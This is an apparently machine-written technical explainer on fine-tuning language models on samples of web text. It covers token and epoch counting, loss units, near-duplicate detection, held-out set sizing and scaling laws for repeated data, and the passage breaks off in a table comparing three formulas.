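# Fine-tuning on a subset of web text: how many epochs are safe and how much data is enough

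## Fine-tuning on a sample of web text: the quantities involved

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one small piece at a time. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous body of general text. Fine-tuning is any further training of the pretrained model, usually on far less text. Researchers who fine-tune on web text rarely use a whole corpus, so they have to decide how large a sample to draw and how many passes, or epochs, to make over it. With too many passes over too little text, the model memorizes the sample and does worse on text it has not seen. But a few repeats can be nearly as useful as new text. Much of the evidence on how much repetition is safe comes from models trained from scratch, and it does not necessarily apply to a model that has already trained on a good part of the web.

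### The corpus and the sample

A web corpus is a collection of text from public web pages. Most begin with Common Crawl, which has archived snapshots of websites since 2007. The November 2026 archive alone contains 2.2 billion pages, or 382 tebibytes of uncompressed content. Raw pages contain a lot of menus, gibberish and duplicate text, which corpus builders try to remove.

Researchers measure the remaining text in tokens, the words or fragments of words that a model takes in and predicts. OpenWebText is an open imitation of the unpublished corpus behind OpenAI's GPT-2, which came from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The Hugging Face user sytelus, in *OpenWebText*, counts 8,013,769 documents and 9.04 billion tokens in it, at 39.8 gigabytes, so a token averages about 4.4 bytes, or a little over four English characters. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*,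 combined 22 sources into 825 gibibytes, including patents, court opinions, computer code and the Enron emails as well as ordinary web pages. FineWeb is by far the largest of the three. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, built it from 96 Common Crawl snapshots and put it at 15 trillion tokens, while *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) gives its size as more than 18.5 trillion.

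Researchers who fine-tune on only a subset of web text often do so because the change they want is small. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) describes removing layer normalisation from GPT-2 Small. This component rescales the numbers passing through the network and makes it harder to work out how the network computes. Heimersheim switched off the normalisation layers one after another while fine-tuning the model on OpenWebText, so that the other parameters could adjust. Since the model did not have to relearn English, about 500 million tokens were enough, and the run took around two hours on one A100 graphics processor.

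At that pace, one pass over all of OpenWebText would take about 37 hours, and one pass over the original FineWeb would take nearly seven years. Disk space is also a constraint. The 15 trillion tokens take up 44 terabytes, according to Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, the article that accompanied the release, while the random sample of 10 billion tokens that Hugging Face (2024) offers for download takes up 27.6 gigabytes.

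Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, repeated the LayerNorm removal on every size of GPT-2, using 300 training steps for the smallest model (124 million parameters) and 800 for the largest (1.5 billion). The amount of data needed grew more slowly than model size. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) also fine-tunes the GPT-2 family on OpenWebText, removing the normalisation gradually.

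### Training loss, held-out loss and their units

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, define fine-tuning as minimising the next-token prediction loss on the target text, with a pretrained model as the starting point. In practice the training program feeds the model a sequence from the sample. At every position the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next, and the program scores it on the probability it gave to the token that actually does. It then nudges all the parameters in the direction that would have improved the score, and moves on to the next batch of sequences. For a text of T tokens the loss is

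ℓ = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t | the tokens before it)

Training loss is this average on the sample. Held-out loss is the same average on text that the researcher keeps out of training. The two stay close during a single pass over fresh text, because the model has not yet trained on any passage it is given. Once passages repeat, training loss can fall without any improvement on other text, so held-out loss is the one to monitor.

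With a natural logarithm the unit is the nat. Papers also report the same quantity in other forms:

- perplexity = e^ℓ, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model just as uncertain;
- bits per token = ℓ / ln 2, or about 1.443 × ℓ;
- bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × ℓ / ln 2, where the fraction is the length of the evaluation text in tokens over its length in bytes.

Gao and colleagues prefer bits per byte because it does not depend on how the tokenizer cuts text into tokens. The losses Baroni and colleagues report for GPT-2 Small before and after 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning on OpenWebText, with normalisation left in place, show why this matters.

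| Evaluation text | Model | Nats per token | Perplexity | Bits per token | Bits per byte (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText, held out | original | 3.101 | 22.2 | 4.47 | 1.09 |
| OpenWebText, held out | fine-tuned | 3.013 | 20.3 | 4.35 | 1.06 |
| The Pile | original | 2.845 | 17.2 | 4.10 | 1.20 |
| The Pile | fine-tuned | 2.851 | 17.3 | 4.11 | 1.21 |

The last column uses the token-to-byte ratios that Gao and colleagues measured with GPT-2's tokenizer: 0.2434 for OpenWebText2, which is closely related to OpenWebText, and 0.29335 for the Pile. The Pile looks like the easier text per token but is harder per byte, because the tokenizer splits code and mathematical markup into many short pieces, each easier to guess than a whole word. Nats per token are fine for comparing two runs on the same held-out text with the same tokenizer, which is the usual case in fine-tuning, but they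 can mislead when comparing across corpora or model families.

### Counting tokens and epochs

An epoch is one full pass over the training sample. Four quantities describe a run: U, the number of unique tokens in the sample, with repeats not counted; D, all the tokens the model processes in training, repeats included; R, the number of epochs; and N, the number of parameters in the model. They fit together as

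D = steps × sequences per step × context length

R = D / U

Heimersheim used batches of 48 sequences with a context length (the number of tokens in one sequence) of 1,024, and accumulated ten batches before each parameter update. One step therefore covers 48 × 10 × 1,024 = 491,520 tokens, so D is about 491.5 million for 1,000 steps.

The 1,000-step run processes 491.5 million tokens, about 5% of the 9.04 billion in OpenWebText. It never has to repeat a token, so its sample is the full 491.5 million tokens and R is 1. If the researcher had saved only 50 million tokens to disk, the same 1,000 steps would amount to 9.8 epochs. The amount of computation would not change, since training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations however often the tokens repeat. For GPT-2 Small, that is about 3.7 × 10^17 operations in either case.

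Papers use different symbols and count epochs differently, so it is easy to be off by one epoch when comparing them. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) count only the passes after the first, so their figure of 3 means R = 4. Bethune and colleagues use D with a subscript for the number of unique fine-tuning tokens, which is U here.

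### The scaling law for unrepeated text

For models trained from scratch, held-out loss falls along a fairly regular curve as the model and its training text grow. The best-known formula for that curve comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and usually goes by the name of the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the held-out loss. E is the lowest loss any model could reach, because even a perfect model cannot always predict which word a writer will choose next. A/N^α is the loss added by having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on too few tokens. Researchers estimate the five constants E, A, B, α and β by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitting the formula to their final losses. The exponents determine how quickly returns diminish. If β were 0.3, doubling D would reduce the data term by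 19%, and halving the term would take ten times as much text.

The law assumes that every training token is new, so D measures both the length of training and the amount of distinct text, which differ when text is repeated. For ten epochs over 50 million tokens, the formula predicts the same loss as for 500 million fresh tokens, which is too optimistic. The excess loss is the held-out loss after training on repeated text minus the held-out loss after equally long training on fresh text.

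Even without repetition, the additive formula is only a convenient approximation. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), it is easy to interpret but often fits significantly worse than the alternatives and lacks theoretical support. It also fits fine-tuning results less well than a product form, L = E + A/(N^α × U^β). Bethune and colleagues fine-tuned models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on samples of 300,000 to 30 million tokens, and took each model at its lowest held-out loss. The product form differed from the measured losses by 0.89% on average, compared with 1.36% for the additive formula. In the product form, the benefit of extra text depends on the size of the model, so constants from a pretraining study are a poor guide to how much a larger fine-tuning sample would help.

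### Overfitting, verbatim memorisation and forgetting

Training a model too long on too little data can cause at least three different problems, which need different measurements, though people often call them all "overfitting". In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a researcher fine-tunes a general-purpose model for many epochs on a small sample of patent filings.

Overfitting means that further training lowers the loss on the sample but raises it on held-out text from the same source. Between the fourth and tenth epochs, the loss on the training patents falls from 2.2 to 1.5 nats, while the loss on patents outside the sample rises from 2.3 to 2.5.

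Verbatim memorisation means that the model reproduces the rest of a training passage word for word when given the start. When the researcher types in the first two lines of one of the filings, the model supplies the rest of the paragraph exactly, including the serial numbers.

Forgetting is a rise in loss on the original pretraining text. Fine-tuning raised the model's loss on general web pages from 2.9 to 3.1 nats, although its loss on unseen patents fell.

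All three can occur in one run. In a typical run by Bethune and colleagues, the training loss fell towards zero as the network memorised the sample, the held-out loss on the target text fell and then rose, and the loss on the pretraining text rose throughout. A training loss near zero is strong evidence of memorisation. At an average loss of ℓ nats per token, the model gives a run of k tokens a probability of e^(−kℓ). For 50 tokens, that is around one in 10^65 at 3 nats and 61% at 0.01 nats. An ordinary average loss doesn't rule out memorisation, because the model may have fully memorised a few passages that appear many times in the sample, so researchers test for memorisation directly by prompting the model.

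Loss on other text can also rise without any repetition. When Baroni and colleagues gave GPT-2 Medium 500 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, its held-out loss on OpenWebText fell from 2.815 to 2.739, while its loss on the Pile rose from 2.516 to 2.575. This is probably not forgetting in the strict sense, since OpenAI did not train GPT-2 on the Pile, but it is the same kind of narrowing. The training schedule also plays a part. In Heimersheim's comparison runs on GPT-2 Small with normalisation, loss on the Pile started at 2.856 and reached 2.905 after 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate (the size of each parameter update). It was 2.850 after 1,200 steps with a rate that warmed up and then decayed. Neither run came close to completing one pass over OpenWebText, so reducing the number of epochs would not have helped.

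### What the sample is for

No single number of epochs is safe for every fine-tuning run, because samples do different jobs.

Sometimes the sample resembles the pretraining text, as OpenWebText does for GPT-2, and the researcher wants to change something inside the network or make a slight adjustment. The model can already predict such text about as well as its size allows, so more unique tokens do little to lower the loss. In the product law above, which Bethune and colleagues fitted to models pretrained on general web text, the exponent on U is 0.01 for OpenWebText2, so ten times as much text would remove about 2% of the loss above the floor.

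The numbers are different for a sample from a distinct domain. For DM Mathematics, a set of school-style problems very unlike ordinary web pages, the same exponent is 0.19, and ten times the text would remove about 35%. The model has a lot to learn from such a sample, which is a reason to train on it for more than one epoch. But the model can also drift further, and in these experiments domains far from the pretraining text were more prone to forgetting.

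A sample can also teach a format or a behaviour, such as answering questions instead of continuing them. Training a model to imitate examples uses the same next-token loss, so Bethune and colleagues count it as fine-tuning too. Held-out loss is a weaker guide here because it depends on the probability the model gives to the exact wording of each held-out answer, which can be low even when the model follows the format perfectly. Someone who cares about the behaviour may reasonably stop at a different epoch from the one with the lowest held-out loss.

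The researcher therefore has to choose how many epochs to run and how many unique tokens to draw. For a fixed training budget, choosing one determines the other, since D = R × U. The common advice that repeating data for up to four epochs is nearly as good as training on new text is based on models trained from scratch. Whether it holds for a pretrained model depends on which of these purposes the sample serves.

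## Drawing the training sample and the held-out text

A researcher with a large corpus can usually avoid the question of how many epochs are safe by drawing more text. Training on fresh tokens takes no more computation than training on repeated ones, and at two bytes each, 500 million tokens fill only a gigabyte of disk. Repetition makes sense when the source is small, or when cleaning and checking the text is expensive. For a sample of OpenWebText or FineWeb, one pass over fresh text should be the default.

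### One pass over fresh text: the LayerNorm runs

Both studies that removed layer normalisation from GPT-2 worked roughly this way. Baroni and colleagues (*Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, ICLR 2026) needed even less text than Heimersheim, whatever the model size. Training for longer did not help, because the gap in loss between models with and without normalisation stayed about the same.

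Both studies included a control run with the same data and schedule but without the change under study. Heimersheim's best model without normalisation had a loss of 3.000 on held-out OpenWebText, while the control, GPT-2 Small fine-tuned with its normalisation in place, reached 2.966. Removing the normalisation therefore raised the loss by 0.034 nats. A comparison with only the original GPT-2 Small, which had a loss of 3.095, would have hidden this increase, because training on OpenWebText lowered the loss by more than removing the normalisation raised it.

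The control runs also isolate what the fine-tuning text does to a model. After 1,000 steps at a constant learning rate, Heimersheim's control had gone from 3.095 to 2.989 on OpenWebText, while its Pile loss had risen by 0.024 to 2.880. Another 1,000 steps took only 0.011 more off the OpenWebText loss but added a further 0.025 to the Pile loss. Baroni and colleagues found the same pattern in their controls at every model size:

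| Control run | Steps | Training tokens | Share of OpenWebText | Change on OpenWebText | Change on the Pile | Change on filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 300 | 157M | 1.7% | −0.088 | +0.006 | +0.021 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 500 | 259M | 2.9% | −0.076 | +0.059 | +0.033 |
| GPT-2 Large | 600 | 310M | 3.4% | −0.038 | +0.091 | +0.073 |
| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 413M | 4.6% | −0.077 | +0.024 | +0.008 |

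Hardly any passage came up twice, so these changes reflect drift towards the kind of text in the sample, not memorisation. Karpathy (2022), who wrote the small training program nanoGPT, describes a "domain gap" between OpenWebText and OpenAI's own corpus. GPT-2 Small starts with a loss of about 3.11 on OpenWebText, and long fine-tuning lowers it to about 2.85.

Part of the drift comes from formatting. Baroni and colleagues found that some tokens common in the Pile, such as the tab character, were missing from OpenWebText, so training on OpenWebText lowers their probability. The last column of the table leaves out Pile sequences that contain such tokens. Without those sequences, the rise is smaller for the three larger models but bigger for GPT-2 Small, so formatting can't explain all of the drift.

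A control run takes little compute at this scale. It took one hour on one graphics processor for GPT-2 Small and 14 hours for GPT-2 XL.

### How repetition gets in unnoticed

A run planned as a single pass can still repeat text. nanoGPT stores the training sample as one long file of tokens. To make up a batch, its loader picks starting positions in the file at random and reads the next 1,024 tokens from each. It keeps no record of the positions it has used, so some text comes up several times before other text comes up at all. The number of times a given token comes up follows a Poisson distribution with mean R = D/U:

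share of tokens that come up k times = e^(−R) × R^k / k!

When D = U, which looks like exactly one epoch, the model never trains on 37% of the text, trains once on another 37%, and trains more than once on the remaining 26%. A researcher who expects to use 50 million unique tokens therefore uses only about 32 million. At R = 4, the model has still not trained on about 2% of the text, and it has trained on 5% eight times or more.

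The problem almost disappears when the file is much larger than the run. If Heimersheim's 491.5 million training tokens came from random positions across all of OpenWebText, R was 0.054, and about 3% of the tokens drawn were drawn more than once. For a small sample, it is better to cut the text into sequences once, shuffle them, work through the whole list and reshuffle for the next epoch. Some larger training programs do this automatically. They also calculate the number of epochs from the number of sequences the user requests, so a run that is longer than the sample continues into a second pass. The number of epochs is worth printing before the run starts.

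A fixed random seed makes a run reproducible, but it can also cause data to repeat when a run is restarted. nanoGPT's training program sets the same seed every time it starts, and its checkpoints do not include the state of the random number generator, so a resumed run draws the same first batches again. In his early tests, Heimersheim kept resuming from saved snapshots and accidentally retrained the model on the same first few batches each time. This seemed to him to work slightly better than the later runs, which never reused data. He did not test that impression, and the early runs also differed in other ways, since he was stopping and resuming some of them by hand whenever the loss had recovered from the removal of a layer. At most, this suggests that a little repetition did no obvious harm.

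The corpus may also contain the same text many times. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word passage 61,036 times in the training part of C4, a cleaned web corpus. One epoch over C4 therefore trains the model on that passage 61,036 times. Such duplicates are a major cause of verbatim memorisation.

Random sampling splits up most pairs of duplicates but can leave many copies of text that is repeated thousands of times. If a researcher keeps 1% of the documents, a sampled document with one duplicate in the corpus has only a 1% chance of having that duplicate in the sample too, but the 61-word passage would still appear about 610 times. Most of the near-duplicate clusters in C4 were pairs, but 280 of them had more than 5,000 members each, and the largest had 250,933. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues removed near-duplicates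 within each crawl separately, so a page that stayed online for years can appear in many crawls.

### Choosing the documents

The sample should come from random documents across the whole corpus, not just the first file, because corpus builders often store text by date or source. FineWeb's files, for instance, are grouped by crawl, so the first few cover only a short period of crawling.

The choice of source can matter more than the effect under study. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained models from scratch on 6.7 billion tokens of Polish text from 1800 to 1918, mostly scanned periodicals with a small share of transcribed literature. The largest model had a held-out loss of 2.674 on the scans and 2.833 on the literature. That difference of 0.16 nats is larger than the total reduction in loss for GPT-2 Small after 1,000 steps on OpenWebText.

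It is best to set the held-out documents aside before drawing the training sample. nanoGPT shuffles the OpenWebText documents and holds out 0.05% of them, or 4,007 documents with 4.43 million tokens. Each document has to stay whole, because if the split cuts through an article, the model trains on the opening and is then tested on the rest, which contains the same names and phrases.

Even a split by document leaves pages from the same website in both the training sample and the held-out text, often with the same author or template. That is acceptable for estimating the loss on more pages from the same mixture of sites. To estimate the loss on unfamiliar sites, the researcher has to assign each whole site to either the training sample or the held-out text. This requires web addresses, which FineWeb includes. The version of OpenWebText that nanoGPT downloads has only a text field, so splitting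 it by site requires finding the addresses elsewhere.

Texts with a common origin need the same care. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) describes a collection of online posts that included altered copies of some posts. After a random split, 29% of the test records had a near-duplicate in the training set. The share fell to 0.37% when the researchers instead split the original posts first, kept altered copies of training posts in the training set, and discarded all other copies. Ordinary web text contains fewer deliberate copies, but adding paraphrases or machine translations to a small sample creates the same risk.

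Before fine-tuning starts, the original model's loss on the training sample should be close to its loss on the held-out text. Karpathy measured the loss of all four sizes of GPT-2 on the training and held-out parts of OpenWebText, and each model's two losses differed by at most 0.02 nats. A larger gap at this point means that the texts differ, and someone who measures the losses only at the end of the run could mistake it for overfitting.

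GPT-2 was probably pretrained on many of the held-out pages, because OpenWebText imitates its training corpus. This can make the absolute loss lower than it would be on new text. The change in loss during fine-tuning is still informative, because the original model had the same prior exposure to the training sample and the held-out text.

### Finding near-duplicates

Exact copies are easy to find. A program computes a hash, a short fingerprint, for each document and looks for matches. But many web pages are identical except for a date or a place name, and their fingerprints differ completely. The standard method for these is MinHash. It treats each document as a set of overlapping runs of words, often five words long, and estimates how much two sets A and B overlap. The measure is the Jaccard index:

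J = (number of runs in both A and B) / (number of runs in A or B or both)

A 100-word text has 96 runs of five consecutive words. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them, so the Jaccard similarity J falls to 91/101, or 0.90. Changing three words, spread out, lowers J to 0.73. This is below the usual threshold of 0.8, so that threshold is stricter than it seems, at least for short texts.

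Comparing the full sets for every pair of documents would take far too long. MinHash gives every run of words a pseudo-random number and keeps only the smallest number in each document. Among all the runs in A and B together, each is equally likely to have the smallest number, and both documents contain that run with probability J. The chance that their smallest numbers match is therefore J too. Repeating this with many different numberings gives each document a list of numbers, its signature. The program divides the signature into r bands of b numbers and looks more closely only at pairs that agree on at least one entire band. A pair with similarity s passes with probability

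P = 1 − (1 − s^b)^r

Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20 numbers, which catches over 99% of pairs with a similarity of 0.8 and fewer than 0.1% of pairs with a similarity of 0.5. Kocur used 8 bands of 8, which needs far less computation but misses 23% of pairs at 0.8. Current practice is similar. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes exact hashing first, then MinHash to find candidates, then a check on edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other. OpenWebText2, an enlarged successor to OpenWebText with 17.1 million documents, comes with duplicates removed by web address and by MinHash.

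Duplicates between the training sample and the held-out text are worse for measurement than duplicates within the sample, because they turn part of the held-out loss into a test of recall. Lee and colleagues counted the validation examples that had a near-duplicate in the training set of four corpora:

- C4: 4.60%
- RealNews, a collection of news articles from the web: 14.35%
- the One Billion Word benchmark, made up of single sentences from the news: 4.92%
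- the English part of Wiki-40B, from Wikipedia: 0.72%

They also checked how near-duplicates affect the evaluation of existing models trained from scratch. Transformer-XL, trained on the One Billion Word benchmark, had a perplexity of 21.77 on the whole validation set, 10.11 on examples with a near-duplicate in the training set, and 23.58 on unique examples. Including the duplicates made the measured loss 0.08 nats lower than the loss on unique text, about as much as fine-tuning on OpenWebText lowers GPT-2 Small's loss.

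These figures are several years old, and many corpora are cleaner now, but held-out text can still appear in the training text after deduplication with MinHash. Kocur removed only 418 of 298,102 documents as near-duplicates, using a Jaccard threshold of 0.8. He then held out a random 1% of the documents and measured their containment, the share of a held-out document's five-word runs that occur anywhere in the training text. Of the 2,944 held-out documents, 51 had a containment of at least 0.9. Some were the same newspaper issue under two library numbers, with a Jaccard index of about 0.75, just under the threshold. Containment also detects a short held-out article inside a much longer training page. If the article makes up a tenth of the page, the Jaccard index is only about 0.1, but the article's containment is 1.

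Researchers who find the same text in both sets have to remove it from one of them. Kocur moved held-out documents with a containment of 0.5 or more back to the training side and repeated the measurement until none remained, moving 180 documents over three rounds. This preserves the training text, but widely reprinted documents then make up a smaller share of the held-out set than of the corpus. Lee and colleagues kept the held-out copy and deleted the training copy. Their approach is better for a small sample from a large corpus, since the held-out set stays random and replacement training documents are easy to find.

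The *Beam Model Technical Report* uses a workable rule, deleting any training document that contains at least 30% of the distinct 13-token runs in any held-out sample. For a held-out article of 1,000 tokens, this amounts to a copied passage of about 310 tokens, so documents with ordinary quotations are kept.

All these methods compare wording. *INFUSER* (2026), which checked for near-duplicates between two training collections, notes that matching 13-word runs at a Jaccard threshold of 0.8 catches near-copies but misses paraphrases and summaries. Two newspapers' separately written reports of the same event will therefore count as different documents. This is reasonable for a general sample of web text, because new pages also cover familiar events. It is a bigger problem when the researcher wants to know whether a model has learnt facts that it did not train on.

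### How much held-out text is enough

Held-out loss is an average over a sample, so it has sampling error. If losses vary across documents with standard deviation s, the standard error over n independent documents is s/√n. With s = 0.5 nats, 2,000 documents give a standard error of 0.011 nats, and the measured average should be within about 0.022 nats of the true one 95% of the time. A standard deviation of 0.5 is realistic, since Kocur scored 8,192 stretches of 1,024 tokens and reported a 95% margin of ±0.012, which implies about 0.55.

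The error is much smaller when two models are scored on the same documents. A difficult document raises both losses, and most of this variation cancels in the difference. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.05, their average over 2,000 documents has a standard error of 0.0011. The table uses these two standard deviations and the average length of an OpenWebText document, about 1,130 tokens.

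| Held-out documents | Approximate tokens | Standard error of one model's loss | Standard error of a difference on the same documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.23M | 0.035 | 0.0035 |
| 2,000 | 2.3M | 0.011 | 0.0011 |
| 4,007 (nanoGPT's split) | 4.4M | 0.008 | 0.0008 |
| 20,000 | 23M | 0.0035 | 0.0004 |

The second 1,000 steps of Heimersheim's control run lowered the OpenWebText loss by 0.011. If each checkpoint were evaluated on a separate random set of 2,000 documents, the difference would have a standard error of 0.016, too large to detect that improvement. Using the same 2,000 documents for both would reduce the standard error to a tenth of the improvement. So 2,000 documents are enough for most fine-tuning experiments, provided every checkpoint and every run uses the same ones. Using the same documents matters even more for a learning curve, where adjacent points may differ by only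 hundredths of a nat.

The figure of 0.05 is an assumption that suits closely related models, such as two checkpoints from one run. Unrelated models have high losses on different documents. When Kocur compared his 107-million-parameter model with an older Polish model of similar size on identical stretches of text, the margin on the difference was about ±0.007 bits per byte, or 0.016 nats per token of his model. That is wider than the margin on his model's loss alone. Researchers should save the loss for each document and calculate the standard deviation of the differences from their own runs.

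The number of independent documents matters more than the number of tokens. Two million tokens from 20 long books are a much poorer sample than two million from 2,000 web pages, because passages from one book resemble each other. Pages from one site also resemble each other, though less.

nanoGPT gives up the advantage of fixed documents, because it draws new random stretches of held-out text for each evaluation. By default it uses 2,400 of them, for a standard error of about 0.01, so two evaluations of the same unchanged model can easily differ by 0.01 or 0.02 nats. Baselines from other people's papers are just as risky. For the original GPT-2 Small on held-out OpenWebText, Karpathy reports 3.12, Baroni and colleagues 3.101 and Heimersheim 3.095. The model is the same in all three cases, and the spread is twice the improvement from Heimersheim's second 1,000 steps.

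### A second source and a final test set

A held-out set from the same corpus cannot show whether the model has become worse on other text. In an extreme case, GPT-2 XL without normalisation had a loss of 2.505 on held-out OpenWebText, only 0.025 above the control, but a mean loss of 130 on the Pile. Baroni and colleagues traced this to three sequences out of 10,000. Each contained tokens or combinations of tokens that did not occur in OpenWebText, such as a tab straight after a line break, and from then on the loss on single tokens reached up to five million nats. The median loss per token on the Pile was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01.

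The second held-out source should therefore be broader than the training sample. A sample of the model's pretraining text is ideal because it measures forgetting directly. If the developer has not published that text, a mixed corpus such as the Pile is a reasonable substitute. The researcher should look at the median and the worst documents as well as the mean, because the standard error formula is of little use when three sequences determine the average. Filtering out the unusual tokens lowered the mean for GPT-2 XL to 2.399, which is a fairer summary of its ordinary performance, but looking only at filtered text would have hidden the fault.

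Finally, the researcher needs a third set of documents, from the same source as the sample, to use once at the end. The researcher uses the ordinary held-out set to choose the stopping point, learning rate and number of epochs, so the best run is chosen partly because it happened to suit those documents. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each evaluation has an independent error of 0.01 nats, the lowest of the ten losses will on average be about 0.015 nats below the true value. The bias is much smaller when every checkpoint is evaluated on the same documents, because most of the error is common to all of them, but it grows with the number of settings the researcher tries.

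The final test set can be the same size as the held-out set, and it needs the same check for near-duplicates against both the training sample and the held-out text. If the researcher changes the run because of the test result and tries again, the test set has become another held-out set, and the next final test needs new documents.

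## What repeated text is worth when a model is trained from scratch

A researcher who can't enlarge a sample can still train on it for more epochs. The extra passes helped if the model's loss is lower after R epochs than after one. The excess loss is how much higher that loss is than it would be after one epoch over R times as much fresh text. After four epochs, a model is usually much better than after one, but slightly worse than it would be with four times the text.

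All the experiments in this section trained models from scratch, so each model had to learn English from the same text that it repeated.

### The four-epoch rule

The advice that training on the same text for up to four epochs is nearly as good as training on new text comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs.

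The rule is based on a smaller set of runs at fixed compute. The models had 2.8, 4.2 or 8.7 billion parameters and trained on 55, 84 or 178 billion tokens respectively, counting repeats. Within each size, only the number of unique tokens changed, from the full total down to about one in 44. The text came from C4 and was reshuffled after every epoch, and the smaller samples were subsets of the larger ones. Each run had its own complete learning-rate schedule.

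An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a held-out loss only 0.5% higher (roughly 0.01 nats) than a model of the same size trained for one epoch on 178 billion. Average scores on 19 language tasks also did not differ significantly up to about four epochs, and the pattern was the same on OSCAR, a noisier web corpus. In a 44-epoch run, the loss started to rise partway through training.

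The rule therefore compares repeated text with fresh text at equal compute. It does not mean that the loss is lowest after four epochs. In the same study, a 146-million-parameter model trained on only 100 million unique tokens did best after 59 epochs, so repetition can keep lowering the loss long after repeated text stops being nearly as good as new text. Getting the lowest possible loss out of those 100 million tokens took around 7,000 times as much compute as the most compute-efficient single-epoch run.

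Small jumps in held-out loss at the start of a new epoch were also temporary. The developers of Galactica, a model trained on scientific text, stopped training soon after such a jump in the fifth epoch, but Muennighoff and colleagues think the developers could have continued.

To predict the loss for other numbers of epochs, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced the training tokens in the Chinchilla law with a smaller quantity, the effective data. They assumed that each repeat of a token is worth a fixed fraction of the previous one. If a repeat loses a share δ of its value each time, the total is a geometric series:

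D′ = U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U + ...

For small δ this is close to

D′ = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/R*))]

The constant R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value. A fit to 182 runs gave an R* of 15.4, which corresponds to a δ of about 6%. The next table uses this value of R*.

| Epochs (R) | Effective data (multiples of U) | Share of R × U | Average value of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
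| 1 | 1.00 | 100% | none repeated |
| 2 | 1.97 | 98% | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.73 | 93% | 0.91 |
| 8 | 6.62 | 83% | 0.80 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 66% | 0.64 |
| 40 | 15.2 | 38% | 0.36 |

Four epochs over 50 million tokens would thus be worth about 186 million fresh tokens, and 16 epochs about 529 million. The sample could never be worth more than 820 million, however many epochs were run. The paper loosely calls R* a "half-life". After 15.4 repeats, another repeat is worth 37% as much as fresh text, and the repeats up to that point are worth 63% on average.

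A small difference in loss is also weak evidence that repeated tokens are worth almost as much as fresh ones, because large models gain little from extra text. With this law's constants, the data term for the 8.7-billion-parameter model is about 0.16 nats of a total loss of 2.2. If each repeated token were worth 0.6 of a fresh token instead of 0.91, the data term after four epochs would be about 0.02 nats higher than with fresh text, a difference few people would notice in practice.

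### Why effective data cannot describe harm

In the formula, every further epoch increases D′, if only slightly, so the data term B/D′^β and the predicted loss keep falling or, at worst, level off. Because D′ is never smaller than U, the predicted loss is never higher than it would be after one epoch over the same sample.

Real models can do much worse than that. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) includes 80 repeated runs that can be compared with one epoch over the same number of unique tokens. Of these, 21 finished with a higher loss than the single epoch, by up to 3.21 bits per byte.

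Muennighoff and colleagues knew about this limitation. Before fitting the formula, they removed most of the runs in which extra epochs raised the loss, arguing that anyone can avoid the harm by stopping earlier. That is reasonable for planning a large pretraining run, but someone with a small sample wants to know when to stop, which the formula can't predict.

In the journal version of the paper, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe an alternative formula in which the exponent β shrinks as the text repeats, so that the loss can eventually rise. It did not work well. The fitted constant was so large that the formula predicted harm from extra epochs only beyond the plotted range, which ended at about 1,000 epochs, and it overestimated the benefit of moderate repetition.

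### Adding a penalty

Lovelace and colleagues kept the Chinchilla law, counted repeated tokens as if they were fresh, and added a separate term for the damage:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(R × U)^β + P × R_D × N/U

R_D is the number of extra epochs, R − 1, and P is a fitted constant. More epochs still reduce the third term, but they increase the last term, which is a penalty. The penalty is larger for larger models and smaller samples, and it is zero when R is 1.

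The models had 15 million to 1 billion parameters and were trained on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of FineWeb, for up to 16 epochs. The runs with repetition used only models with 25 to 500 million parameters and 50 to 800 million unique tokens. For those runs, the new formula explained 95% of the variation in loss, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula. A version of the new formula with four fitted constants explained 99%. In that version, the damage from repetition grows roughly as R_D^1.7, where R_D is the number of extra epochs, so each extra epoch does more harm than the one before.

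Because the simple formula has one term that falls and one that rises, it has a minimum. Setting the derivative with respect to R to zero gives the number of epochs with the lowest loss:

R_best = [β × B × U^(1 − β) / (P × N)]^(1/(1 + β))

The FineWeb runs gave β = 0.427, B = 4,964 and P = 0.023 nats. For a model with 124 million parameters (the size of GPT-2 Small) and 250 million unique tokens, the best number of epochs is about 15, or about 13 with the four-constant version. For a model with 1 billion parameters and the same text, both versions give three or four epochs.

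Lovelace and colleagues also tested the formula on new runs, because a formula that fits old runs well can still predict new ones poorly. They fixed the compute and the number of unique tokens, used each of three formulas to choose a model size and number of epochs, and trained the three resulting models. The table gives each model's held-out perplexity, where lower is better.

| Unique tokens | Compute (operations) | Chinchilla law, repeats counted as fresh | Effective data | Additive penalty |
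|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250M | 5 × 10^18 | 280M parameters, 12 epochs: 25.31 | 500M, 7 epochs: 23.91 | 700M, 5 epochs: 22.90 |
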